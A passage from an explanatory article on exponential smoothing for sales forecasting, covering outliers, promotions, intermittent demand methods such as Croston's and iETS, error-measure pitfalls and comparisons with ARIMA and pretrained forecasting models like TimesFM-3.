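Suppose a garden chair has been on sale from January to August, and its seasonally adjusted level at the end of August is 52 units. With a group seasonal factor of 0.4 for December, the forecast for that month is 21 units. A non-seasonal model fitted to the raw sales would instead forecast about 85 units, the August figure, and the retailer would order about four times as many chairs as it needs.

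Seasonal factors borrowed from a group can be wrong for a product that doesn't fit the group. An office chair in the garden furniture category, for example, would get a false summer peak in its forecast. Once a product has two or three years of its own data, averaging its own seasonal factors with the group's is a sensible compromise.

### Outliers and level shifts

Suppose a product has sold 100 units every month and then sells 200. Sales will return to 100 if this was a one-off bulk order, but stay at 200 if a competitor has closed. The table shows the level after each month under simple smoothing.

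| Month | One-off, α = 0.3 | One-off, α = 0.8 | Lasting shift, α = 0.3 | Lasting shift, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.0 | 180.0 | 130.0 | 180.0 |
| 2 | 121.0 | 116.0 | 151.0 | 196.0 |
| 3 | 114.7 | 103.2 | 165.7 | 199.2 |
| 4 | 110.3 | 100.6 | 176.0 | 199.8 |
| 5 | 107.2 | 100.1 | 183.2 | 200.0 |

At the end of month 1, no method can distinguish a one-off order from a lasting shift using the sales alone. After a one-off order, the later one-month-ahead forecasts are too high by 100 units in total for either α, but with α = 0.8, 80 of those units are in the first of these forecasts. A planner who orders four months of stock at the end of month 1 would order 120 units too many with α = 0.3 and 320 too many with α = 0.8. After a lasting shift, the smaller α gives larger forecast errors.

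An outlier also widens the prediction intervals. If a product's errors have a standard deviation of 5 units, a single error of 100 in three years of data raises it to about 17. In a seasonal model with γ = 0.1, an outlier that doubles December's sales also raises the next December's factor by 10%.

To find outliers, software can split each series into trend, season and remainder, and flag remainders far outside the interquartile range. The course page *Practical Forecasting Issues* suggests starting with a limit of 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, and moving to 3 if that flags ordinary variation. For a large catalogue, 3 is the better start. Three years of monthly data for 50,000 products contain 1.8 million figures. If all the remainders were normally distributed, a limit of 1.5 would flag about 12,500 of them, while a limit of 3 would flag about four.

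Robust smoothing limits the damage from outliers without a separate search for them. The method in *Robust forecasting with exponential and Holt–Winters smoothing* (2010) cleans each observation before the usual update and also chooses the smoothing parameters robustly. In simulations, it forecast well with and without outliers. In *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, Crevits and Croux extend the idea to damped trends and seasonality, and add a robust information criterion so software can still select the model form automatically.

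Limiting the effect of outliers also slows the response to real shifts. Suppose a simple robust rule caps every error at 10 units. With α = 0.3, the bulk order then raises the level only from 100 to 103, but after a lasting shift to 200, the level rises by just 3 units a month and takes 30 months to reach 190. Practical methods also update their estimate of the normal error size, which shortens the delay.

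When a planner knows the shift is real, a regressor that is 0 before the shift and 1 afterwards lets the level jump at once. Deleting the older data would also work, but it discards the seasonal pattern in those years.

### Promotions, prices and holidays

A promotion looks like an outlier to a model that doesn't know about it. ETS can include the information as a regressor xₜ, which is 1 in promotion months and 0 otherwise:

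yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + δxₜ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

If a promotion lifts sales from 100 to 160, a model with α = 0.3 and no promotion regressor raises its level to 118 and over-forecasts the next month. With the regressor included and its coefficient δ = 60, the error is zero and the level stays at 100. The same approach works for prices and for Easter, which a fixed monthly factor cannot capture because it falls in March in some years and April in others.

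R's ets() function accepts no regressors, but adam() does. *ADAM is Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model* lists options to include every regressor, select among them, or let their coefficients adapt over time. The function can also ignore outliers, add a regressor for each, or select among those regressors. Its default detection level is 99%, so it would flag about one month in a hundred even in clean data.

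If a regressor for promotions is estimated from three past promotions and the noise is 10 units a month, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 6 units at best. If every past promotion took place in November, the model can't separate the promotion's effect from the seasonal effect, and its forecasts will be wrong in the first year the promotion moves to October. The forecast also requires future values of each regressor, which a firm has for its own prices but not for the weather.

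### Long and multiple seasonal cycles

Hourly calls to a support centre follow a daily cycle of 24 hours and a weekly one of 168. A single seasonal component with m = 168 covers both, but it has 167 free starting values and updates each seasonal value only once a week. R's ets() doesn't fit a component this long. In automatic mode, it ignores seasonality for any period above 24 and gives a warning, which is easy to miss when fitting thousands of series.

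The simplest repair is to decompose the series before smoothing. A procedure such as STL (seasonal and trend decomposition using loess, a local regression method) estimates the seasonal pattern. The software subtracts the pattern, fits a non-seasonal ETS model to the rest, and adds the latest seasonal cycle back to the forecasts. The course slides *Some practical forecasting issues* list this combination for ordinary quarterly and monthly data too. The usual prediction intervals treat the seasonal pattern as known, so they are too narrow when the pattern is changing.

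Double seasonal smoothing, which James Taylor introduced in 2003, keeps both cycles in the model. For the support centre, with d for the daily component and w for the weekly one, it is

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + dₜ₋₂₄ + wₜ₋₁₆₈ + εₜ

The daily component gets a correction for each hour every day, so it can follow a change in opening hours quickly, while the weekly component captures the differences between Mondays and Sundays. *Automatic forecasting with a modified exponential smoothing state space framework* allows several cycles and adds a Box-Cox transformation (a family that includes the logarithm) and an ARMA model for any autocorrelation left in the errors. The method's accuracy was competitive with the best methods in the M and M3 competitions on their data, and it also handled call-centre and electricity series with more than one cycle.

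A later version, TBATS, replaces the separate seasonal values with pairs of sine and cosine waves. For daily sales, three pairs for the weekly pattern and five for the yearly one would take 16 seasonal states, compared with 370 for separate values. The waves can also have a period of 365.25 days. They suit smooth patterns, but a sharp peak such as Black Friday still needs a regressor.

### Zeros in the sales history

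A zero in the data can mean that nobody wanted the product or that nobody could buy it. *Why do zeroes happen?* (Svetunkov and Sroginis, 2025) lists stockouts, closed shops, discontinued products and recording errors among the artificial causes. If customers want 10 units every month but the shelf is empty for three months of the year, average monthly sales are 7.5 units, and a firm that uses this average as its forecast and orders to match will run out again.

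Stock records are the best way to identify such months, because they are hard to infer from sales. Svetunkov and Sroginis cite a rule-based detection system, checked by physical audits, that found about a third of the cases.

The zeros that remain are intermittent demand, meaning that sales occur at irregular intervals. Some practitioners switch methods when zeros exceed 10, 15 or 20% of the data, but Svetunkov and Sroginis find no theoretical reason for any of these thresholds. In extreme cases, there are very few sales to learn from. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) includes a collection of 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts in which 90% of the monthly values are zero, so an average part has sales in about eight months over seven years.

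### Croston's method and its corrections

A part that sells 6 units every third month averages 2 a month. An ordinary additive model assumes normal errors around that average, which gives a 95% interval from −3.5 to 7.5 units. The interval includes negative sales, which are impossible, and the model gives zero sales no special probability, although two-thirds of months have none.

Another problem with simple smoothing is that its forecast is highest just after a sale, when firms usually reorder. With α = 0.3, the level settles into a cycle of 2.74 just after a sale, 1.92 a month later and 1.34 just before the next one.

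In 1972, J. D. Croston proposed smoothing the size of the sales and the interval between them separately, and updating both only when a sale occurs. The monthly forecast is the size divided by the interval. Suppose the estimates are 6 units and 3 months, and the next sale is 10 units after 4 months. With a smoothing parameter of 0.2, the size rises to 6.8 and the interval to 3.2, so the forecast rises from 2.0 to 2.13. According to Svetunkov and Sroginis, academics neglected the method for more than 20 years, until studies in the 1990s showed that it worked well in practice.

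Croston's forecasts are too high on average because the method divides by an uncertain interval estimate. If that estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4 months, the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 0.375, which is more than the 0.333 from dividing by the average interval of 3 months. The Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) multiplies the forecast by 1 − α/2, where α is the smoothing parameter for the interval. In the example, this lowers 2.13 to 1.91.

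Neither version lowers its forecast when a product stops selling, because both update only after a sale. The method of Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (TSB) instead updates a smoothed probability of a sale every month. If that probability starts at 1/3 and the part sells nothing for a year, a smoothing parameter of 0.1 reduces it to 0.094. With an average size of 6 units, the forecast falls from 2 to 0.56 units a month, while Croston's stays at 2.

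A popular scheme sorts products by the average interval between sales, with a cut-off of 1.32 periods, and by the squared coefficient of variation of sale sizes, with a cut-off of 0.49. Its original purpose was to choose between Croston's method and SBA. Svetunkov and Sroginis complain that many practitioners now calculate the categories but don't use them.

### State-space models for intermittent demand

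Croston's method and its corrections forecast mean demand, but a stock decision requires a high quantile of demand over the lead time. Svetunkov and Boylan, in *iETS*, provide a model for this quantile. They write sales as yₜ = oₜzₜ, where oₜ is 1 if a sale occurs and 0 if not, and zₜ is its size. The size follows a multiplicative ETS model with a distribution that excludes negative values. A second ETS model gives the probability that oₜ equals 1. One version of this second model leads to Croston's method and another to TSB.

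If the probability of a sale is always 1, the model becomes ordinary ETS. Forecasters can therefore use an information criterion to decide whether a product needs the intermittent part, without setting a cut-off for the share of zeros. The estimated smoothing parameter for demand sizes tends to be too high, as it does in Croston's method and TSB.

Svetunkov and Boylan demonstrate the model on a simulated product whose mean monthly demand falls in steps from 3 units to 0.1. After 45 months, the forecast probability of a sale is roughly 0.2, which helps a manager decide whether to drop the product. The model forecasts total demand of 0.31 units over the next five months, with a 95% upper limit of 1.21, so the firm should stock two. Because the data were simulated, the true demand is known. It has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5 over those months, and two units is the smallest stock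 that covers at least 95% of cases, which matches the model's answer.

Damato and colleagues' alternative, TWEES, uses a Tweedie distribution, which treats a month's sales as a random number of orders, each of random size. If orders average 0.4 a month, the probability of no sales is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Separate smoothing recursions update the mean and the probability of a sale. In their experiments on four collections of series, TWEES was among the most accurate models.

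### How MASE can reward an empty shelf

The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of demand, and when a product sells in fewer than half of all months, its median is zero. For the part that sells 6 units every third month, a constant forecast of 2 is right on average, but a forecast of zero has the lower MASE:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | MASE | Mean squared error | Average bias |
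|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 12 | −2 |

A firm that selected its method by MASE would choose a forecast of zero and stop ordering the part. Squared error ranks the two forecasts correctly because the mean minimizes it. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found a similar disagreement in practice. Google's TimesFM-3 beat the intermittent-demand methods on MASE but did worse than the Croston family on a scaled squared error.

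Accuracy and service also conflict in real orders. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 methods on spare parts from a live logistics contract by replaying 20,330 orders with a six-month lead time. An order counted as filled only if every item in it was available. The more accurate methods tended to give worse service (the correlation between accuracy ranks and service ranks was −0.555). A weighted moving average ranked first in accuracy, and Croston's method ranked 35th. The accurate methods had little bias or forecast too low, while the intermittent-demand methods forecast too high, which led to more stock.

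All the methods used the same safety factor. A firm can also raise its stock by increasing that factor with an unbiased forecast, which makes the cost visible, so this isn't a recommendation for biased forecasts. The accuracy measure was unusual because it scaled each part's error by the error of a three-month average over the same test window. Chin and colleagues also cite earlier work on smoother retail sales that found a weakly positive link between accuracy and stock performance. For slow sellers, a firm should compare methods by bias, squared error and the stock needed to reach a given service level, not by MASE.

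### How often to re-estimate and re-select

Updating the level, trend and season with each month's sales takes almost no computation. Re-estimating the smoothing parameters takes one fit per product, and re-selecting the form takes a fit for every candidate. Many systems do all three every month. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, found on large sets of monthly and daily series that re-estimating some parameters without re-selecting the form could be at least as accurate as the full update, with much less computation.

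If monthly re-selection is unnecessary, a firm could wait for evidence that a product's form has stopped working. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, derives a rule for this. Let q be the probability that the current form is wrong enough to matter, K the number of months the damage would last, B the monthly loss that a new form would avoid, and R the cost of re-selecting. The firm should re-select when

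q × K × B > R

With q = 0.1, K = 8 and B = $20, the expected saving is $16. That easily covers a few seconds of computing, but not the half hour an analyst would spend approving the new model.

Katz tested a practical version on 47,982 monthly M4 series. Each model used the latest 36 months of data, and each policy forecast from 36 successive months. All policies re-estimated the parameters every month and differed only in when they re-selected the form from up to twelve candidates. The trigger policy checked each series every six months. It fitted all the candidates to the first 24 months of the window, compared their errors on the last 12, and switched to the best one if its MASE was at least 0.8 lower than the current form's. It also re-selected by AICc whenever a form was eight months old.

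The table shows results for forecasts up to three months ahead, relative to monthly re-selection. Instability is the average change in the forecast for the same month from one run to the next.

| Re-selection | Error | Computing time | Instability | Searches per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 36 |
| Every 4 months | 1.0000 | 0.282 | 0.947 | 9 |
| Every 8 months | 1.0006 | 0.167 | 0.941 | 5 |
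| Every 12 months | 1.0022 | 0.114 | 0.938 | 3 |
| Trigger, or after 8 months | 1.0022 | 0.283 | 0.937 | 5.1 |
| Never | 1.0087 | 0.060 | 0.921 | 1 |

Never changing the form lowers accuracy by less than 1%, so no policy for changing it can improve accuracy much. At this horizon, the trigger was slightly worse than a fixed eight-month schedule, because the model that did best over twelve validation months often did so by chance.

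At longer horizons, the trigger helped a little. On the 38,134 series long enough for forecasts up to 18 months ahead, the MASE was 1.1858 for the eight-month schedule and 1.1815 for the trigger, which was 0.4% lower but took about 70% more computing time. Using the trigger only for timing and the AICc to select the new form gave a MASE of 1.1841, but this version was more accurate than the eight-month schedule at every horizon, including three months. Re-selecting every four months also gave 1.1841.

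Katz also tried a tracking signal, an older method that divides the smoothed forecast error by the smoothed absolute error and raises an alarm when the ratio is far from zero. Gardner had left tracking signals out of the 2005 review because the subject had disappeared from the literature. In Katz's test, they did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches. After each reset, three errors with the same sign were enough to set off the alarm, which happens by chance a quarter of the time.

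The timing of re-selection can matter in cases that the M4 averages don't show. In Katz's simulations, monthly re-selection was best after a lasting level shift. When 3% of the observations were outliers, re-selecting only when triggered gave errors 11% lower than monthly re-selection, which kept choosing model forms that fit the contaminated data. Katz set the trigger thresholds on the same M4 series used to compare the policies, so the small differences between policies on M4 may not carry over to another firm's products.

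A sensible default is to re-estimate the parameters every month and re-select the model form every four to eight months, as well as whenever a planner confirms a lasting change. For 100,000 products, re-selecting every eight months would cut the average monthly run from the earlier figure of 22 hours to under four.

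## Accuracy against ARIMA, machine learning and foundation models

A firm that applies ETS correctly may still get more accurate forecasts from another method. The evidence comes mostly from public forecasting contests and, since about 2024, from benchmarks built to rank large neural networks. Exponential smoothing is usually the baseline in both, and it has become easier to beat over time.

### The M competitions

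Exponential smoothing forecast as well as ARIMA or better in a 1979 comparison, in the first M competition of 1982 and again in M3 in 2000. In the 1970s, ARIMA models had fitted past data more closely than any rival, and many statisticians expected them to forecast better too. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the results to overfitting, especially by large ARIMA models.

The ARIMA specialists in the first M competition modelled only 111 of its 1,001 series, because they had to identify each model by hand. The result is therefore better evidence about the expert procedure of 1982 than about today's automatic ARIMA, which selects the model by AICc. In most of the recent comparisons below, automatic ARIMA is somewhat more accurate than automatic ETS.

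The Theta method won M3, which had 3,003 series. It fits a straight line a + bt to the seasonally adjusted data, then makes a second series in which every observation lies twice as far from that line. The forecast is the average of the extended line and a simple smoothing forecast of the second series. In 2003 Hyndman and Billah showed that the procedure is simple smoothing with a drift of half the line's slope. For a long series, the forecast h months ahead is

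ℓₙ + (b/2)(h − 1 + 1/α)

where ℓₙ is the ordinary smoothed level. With a level of 200, a slope of 2 and α = 0.3, this gives 203.3 for next month and 214.3 for month 12. If the data follow the line closely, the level lags behind them, and the line itself would give 206.7 and 228.7. Theta therefore goes exactly halfway between a flat forecast and a straight one. That is a cautious treatment of trend, much like damping, and it probably explains why so plain a method won.

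Slawek Smyl won the 2018 M4 competition, which had 100,000 series, with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step. Smoothing equations estimate a level and seasonal factors for each series. Dividing the data by these leaves values near 1, which a single network shared by many series extrapolates. If the level is 200, the December factor is 1.4 and the network's output is 1.05, the forecast is 200 × 1.4 × 1.05 = 294. Smyl fitted the smoothing parameters and the network together. The hybrid's sMAPE was almost 10% lower than that of the main benchmark, an average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this benchmark.

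None of these contests supplied prices, promotions or stock records, which retailers often have. They could therefore show only which method best extrapolates a series from its own past.

The 2020 M5 competition was closer to a retailer's forecasting problem. Teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, using prices and a calendar of events. The winning team and most of the other leaders used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The strongest benchmark used automatic exponential smoothing to forecast each product in each store, then added up those forecasts to get the higher-level totals. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat it.

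The M5 winner's average error was 22% below that of the smoothing benchmark. That average covers twelve levels of aggregation, from single products to all ten stores together, and at the level of one product in one store the gain was only about 3%. The tree models also used prices and events and learned from all products at once, while the benchmark used only each product's own history, so we can't tell from M5 how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the extra information. The competition also covered only one retailer and one test period. Petropoulos and colleagues add that one entry based on exponential smoothing did exceptionally well at the level of individual products. They also ran their own comparison of small sets of smoothing and ARIMA models with machine learning on retail data, and argue that a retailer can use the simpler models without losing accuracy.

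### Pretrained models and fev-bench

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a great many series. It can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared nine such models with statistical and machine-learning methods on 100 forecasting tasks from public data.

A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods, over all tasks, in which it has the lower error. Its skill score is its average reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive forecast. One version of the skill score covers point forecasts, using MASE, and another covers the forecast distribution, using errors at nine quantiles from the 10th to the 90th percentile. All figures are percentages.

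| Method | Skill, point | Skill, distribution | Win rate, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5 | 47.3 | 91.4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 30.2 | 42.2 | 79.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 26.5 | 38.9 | 67.0 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 34.4 |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4 | 20.7 | 45.5 |
| AutoARIMA | 11.6 | 21.3 | 41.4 |
| AutoTheta | 11.0 | 5.5 | 27.9 |
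| AutoETS | 2.3 | −26.8 | 33.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.6 |

The distribution forecasts of AutoETS, the automatic ETS in the Python library StatsForecast, score 27% worse here than those of the seasonal naive method. Yet AutoETS wins more comparisons than AutoTheta, whose skill score is 32 points higher. This can only happen if AutoETS does reasonably well on most tasks and very badly on a few.

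The skill score is based on a geometric mean of error ratios, with each ratio capped at 100. Over 100 tasks, halving the naive error on one task lowers the mean ratio by 0.7%, while one failure at the cap raises it by 4.7%. If AutoETS matched AutoTheta's average on 94 tasks and hit the cap on six, its skill score would be −25%. A dozen tasks with ten times the naive error would have the same effect. A few large failures could therefore explain AutoETS's score. This is an inference from the averages, but it also fits the gap between the two skill scores. The point forecasts are slightly better than naive, so the failures must lie mainly in the prediction intervals, which can widen explosively in some ETS forms. AutoETS ran out of time on three tasks, but these don't explain its score because Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score on them.

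Even without its failures, ETS would trail the pretrained models by a wide margin on this benchmark. It is less clear how much this matters to a planner with monthly data, because only 17 of the 100 tasks are monthly, quarterly or yearly, and 24 use observations less than an hour apart. The gap narrowed but stayed large when Shchur and colleagues gave each frequency equal weight. The statistical ensemble's win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, and Chronos-2's skill fell from 47.3 to 44.1.

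Newer models have extended the lead only slightly. In the standings published in September 2026 in *t0*, by Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), Google's TimesFM-3 leads with a distribution skill of 48.7, ahead of Chronos-2 at 47.3 and the team's own t0-beta at 46.7. TimesFM-3's average error is therefore less than 3% below that of Chronos-2, which led in the original paper. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model for ordinary data tables that came sixth of 29 methods, although its developers had not tuned it on time series. Adding new methods doesn't change existing skill scores, so AutoETS's score is the same as before.

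### TimesFM-3 on nine known processes

A pretrained model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the benchmark series. *Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026) avoids this problem by generating new series. It simulates nine processes at four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), with 200 series for each of the 36 combinations, or 7,200 in total. Each series has twelve further observations to forecast.

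Four of the processes are ARIMA models, one of them seasonal, and a fifth is ETS(A,A,A). The others are a drifting level with one large jump, S-curve growth, intermittent demand, and a series with changing volatility. AutoETS, AutoARIMA and the other classical methods received the true seasonal period of 12, while TimesFM-3 received only the series values.

The seasonal processes gave the most striking results. The table shows the average MASE, with two versions of automatic ETS.

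| Process | Months | Seasonal naive | ETS, StatsForecast | ETS, R | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,A,A) | 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 3.30 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| ETS(A,A,A) | 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| ETS(A,A,A) | 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ETS(A,A,A) | 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
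| Seasonal ARIMA | 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

With two years of data simulated from an ETS process, automatic ETS had 2.7 times the error of repeating last year's figures, because the AICc penalty was too large for a seasonal model to be selected. For all 200 series, AutoETS chose ETS(A,N,N) or ETS(M,N,N), neither of which is seasonal. The simulated seasonal pattern started with a standard deviation about 3.5 times that of the noise. In the earlier calculation, that ratio had to be nearly 3.9 for a seasonal model to have the lower AICc with two years of data. Specifying a seasonal component by hand would very probably have avoided the failure.

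Once the series covered four years or more, AutoARIMA became more accurate than TimesFM-3, by 21 to 24% on the seasonal ARIMA data and by 4 to 12% on the ETS data. On the seasonal ARIMA data, TimesFM-3 was also less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast at every series length. Adding the month of the year as an input increased TimesFM-3's error in seven of eight scenarios.

Over all 36 scenarios, the study divides each method's error by that of the best method in the same scenario.

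| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst, without two-year seasonal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| ETS, ARIMA and Theta averaged | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than AutoARIMA in 11 scenarios and less accurate in 9, so neither clearly beats the other. It had a lower error than AutoETS in 25 scenarios and a higher error in 3. AutoETS was the best method in only two scenarios, both on the process with a jump. Apart from the jump, that process is John Muth's model, which suits simple exponential smoothing.

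The main argument for TimesFM-3 is its low worst-case ratio, since a firm with 50,000 products can't find every bad forecast. This advantage held up fairly well when the researchers drew new parameters for every series and added outliers and heavy-tailed noise. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while every classical method's was at least 2.09. But the comparison depends heavily on the seasonal naive forecast, which set the standard on two-year data. When the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of knowing the period, that standard disappeared. AutoARIMA's worst ratio then fell to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55, even though its forecasts for the worst scenario had not improved.

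The four other foundation models in the study were less robust. Their worst ratios ranged from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, so AutoARIMA's 2.22 is about as good as the best of them. This matters to businesses because TimesFM-3's licence excludes commercial use.

The advantage also fades at longer horizons. In a second run with a 48-month horizon, TimesFM-3's worst ratio for months 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.67 for AutoETS and 1.41 for AutoARIMA, excluding the S-curve. On the S-curve with the longest history, sales had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began. On average, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by month 48, and two other foundation models also forecast declines. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.35 for AutoETS and 1.11 for seasonal naive. Nobody yet knows what in the networks causes this. Anyone using such a model for a three-year capacity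 plan should first compare its forecast with the recent sales level.

### Two programs, one label

For the seasonal ARIMA data with 96 months, the two ETS columns in the seasonal table show 2.41 and 1.04, although they should be nearly identical because both programs fit the same family and select by AICc. StatsForecast's parameter search stopped at a γ near zero, which keeps the seasonal pattern almost fixed, while R's search found a high γ that gave the same model form a much higher likelihood. The seasonal pattern in these series drifts from year to year, so forecasts that hold it almost fixed soon become inaccurate.

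The error on that scenario comes from a software failure, which makes ETS look less accurate than it is. R's version of ETS beat TimesFM-3 by 6 to 9% in five of the six scenarios with at least four years of seasonal data, while StatsForecast's version clearly beat it in only two. Replacing the failed result with R's lowers the worst ratio for ETS outside the two-year series from 2.72 to 2.13. A routine comparison with the seasonal naive forecast, which scored 1.01, would have exposed the bad fits.

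fev-bench used StatsForecast too, in a slightly older version. Some of AutoETS's poor score there may come from the same search, though no one has rerun the benchmark with R's ets() to find out.

### Slow sellers and interval coverage

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 26% below that of the best general-purpose method, but forecasting zero for every month gave an even lower MASE. About 70% of the simulated months had no sales, so TimesFM-3's point forecast, which is a median, was close to zero.

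Averaging the model's nine quantiles instead gives a forecast close to the mean, and this removed nearly all the bias. Its squared error was then about the same as that of the Croston family and of an average of the product's past sales. For the whole distribution, the deciles of past sales and Svetunkov and Boylan's iETS both scored slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. The simulated demand was independent from one month to the next, which suits methods based on past averages. A product whose demand is dying out would be a harder test for them.

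TimesFM-3 did better on interval coverage, at least in the simulation. Its 80% intervals contained between 80 and 83% of outcomes at each series length, averaged over the nine processes. AutoETS also averaged close to the target, at 79%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its coverage was 62% on the ARIMA process with a drift, 69% on the ETS process and 99% on the process with a jump, which inflated the estimated variance. TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 70 to 86% across the processes. After the jump, its intervals were about half as wide as those of the classical methods and still contained enough outcomes.

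TimesFM-3 gives no quantile above the 90th percentile, so a planner setting safety stock to run out in only 5% of lead times has to extrapolate. Some other models provide more extreme quantiles. When Meyer and colleagues checked Chronos-2 on twelve benchmark tasks, 94.7% of outcomes fell below its 95th percentile, although only 74% fell within its 80% interval.

### Real series

The study's M4 test is easier to compare with the contests. The researchers took 1,000 monthly series with at least ten years of history and forecast the official 18-month test period. The overall score is the average of sMAPE and MASE, each divided by the same measure for a naive forecast on seasonally adjusted data. Lower is better, and a score of 1 matches the naive forecast.

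| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| M4 runner-up, a weighted combination | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid, M4 winner | 0.848 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.862 |
| ETS, ARIMA and Theta averaged | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| AutoETS | 0.900 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

TimesFM-3 beat AutoETS by about 4%, but a simple average of three classical methods came within 1% of TimesFM-3. The best entries from 2018 still outperform every pretrained model in the study. In a wider test with up to three forecast origins per series, TimesFM-3 had a lower error than AutoETS on 54% of series, a significant but small advantage. It did not differ detectably from AutoARIMA or the classical average.

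Over the same test period, 80% intervals contained 78% of outcomes for AutoETS and 76% for TimesFM-3, so the coverage advantage found in simulation did not appear here.

These histories have a median length of more than 23 years, and few products have histories that long. The researchers therefore repeated the forecasts using only the last part of each history. The table gives the MASE.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
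|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| ETS, ARIMA and Theta averaged | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With two years of data, AutoETS's error was 8% above TimesFM-3's but well below the seasonal naive forecast's. On the simulated series, by contrast, AutoETS had done almost three times worse than naive. Many M4 series have a weaker season or a stronger trend than the simulated ones, so leaving out the season adds less error. Having only two years of data is a real problem for AutoETS with strongly seasonal products such as sunscreen and Christmas cards, but a much smaller one with an average series.

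Pretrained models in general seem to work well with short histories. When Meyer and colleagues cut the input of their smaller model, t0-alpha, to the last 64 observations, its error rose by only 3.7% on daily and less frequent data, but by 42% on hourly data.

The last test used 101 monthly US economic series, with forecasts for January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in 2023, so they can't have included the values being forecast. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, followed among these methods by the classical average at 0.556, AutoETS at 0.572 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The only significant difference involving TimesFM-3 was its lead over seasonal naive. A few series raised its average error because it extended recent movements, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024, much too far, but its median error was lower than AutoETS's. All 101 series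 cover the same eighteen months of one economy, so they amount to far fewer than 101 independent tests, and the comparison could have missed a modest real advantage for either side.

### Test data seen in training

A model that was trained on the test data can score well without being able to forecast. *Foundation or Formula?* cites an audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. The audit also found that an overlap of as little as 0.1% between training and test data can shift the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

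Contamination makes a test score worthless if the training data include the test months. If they include only earlier months of the same series, the model hasn't seen the answers, but it is no longer forecasting an unfamiliar product. The first Chronos models were trained on M4's monthly series with the final 18 months held out, so a good M4 result from that family is weaker evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar series than it seems.

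fev-bench relies on developers to declare any overlap. Shchur and colleagues then replace the model's score on the affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt, which declared none. When they dropped the ten affected tasks for a group of models instead, the ranking stayed the same. Honest declaration is still the weak point, and Amazon researchers built both the benchmark and the Chronos models that did well on it.

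A newer benchmark, TIME, uses 50 datasets chosen from outside the public training collections. In Meyer and colleagues' tables, TimesFM-3's distribution error is 54% below that of the seasonal naive method on the older GIFT-Eval benchmark and 46% below it on TIME. Its lead in point forecasts is slightly larger on TIME, so the results don't consistently show the drop expected from contamination. Pretrained models can clearly forecast series that were not in their training data, but it remains uncertain how much of their lead over ETS on the older benchmarks is due to contamination.

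Simulated data aren't entirely neutral either. TimesFM-3's developers trained it partly on artificial series, which may resemble some of the nine processes.

### Weak baselines and missing companies

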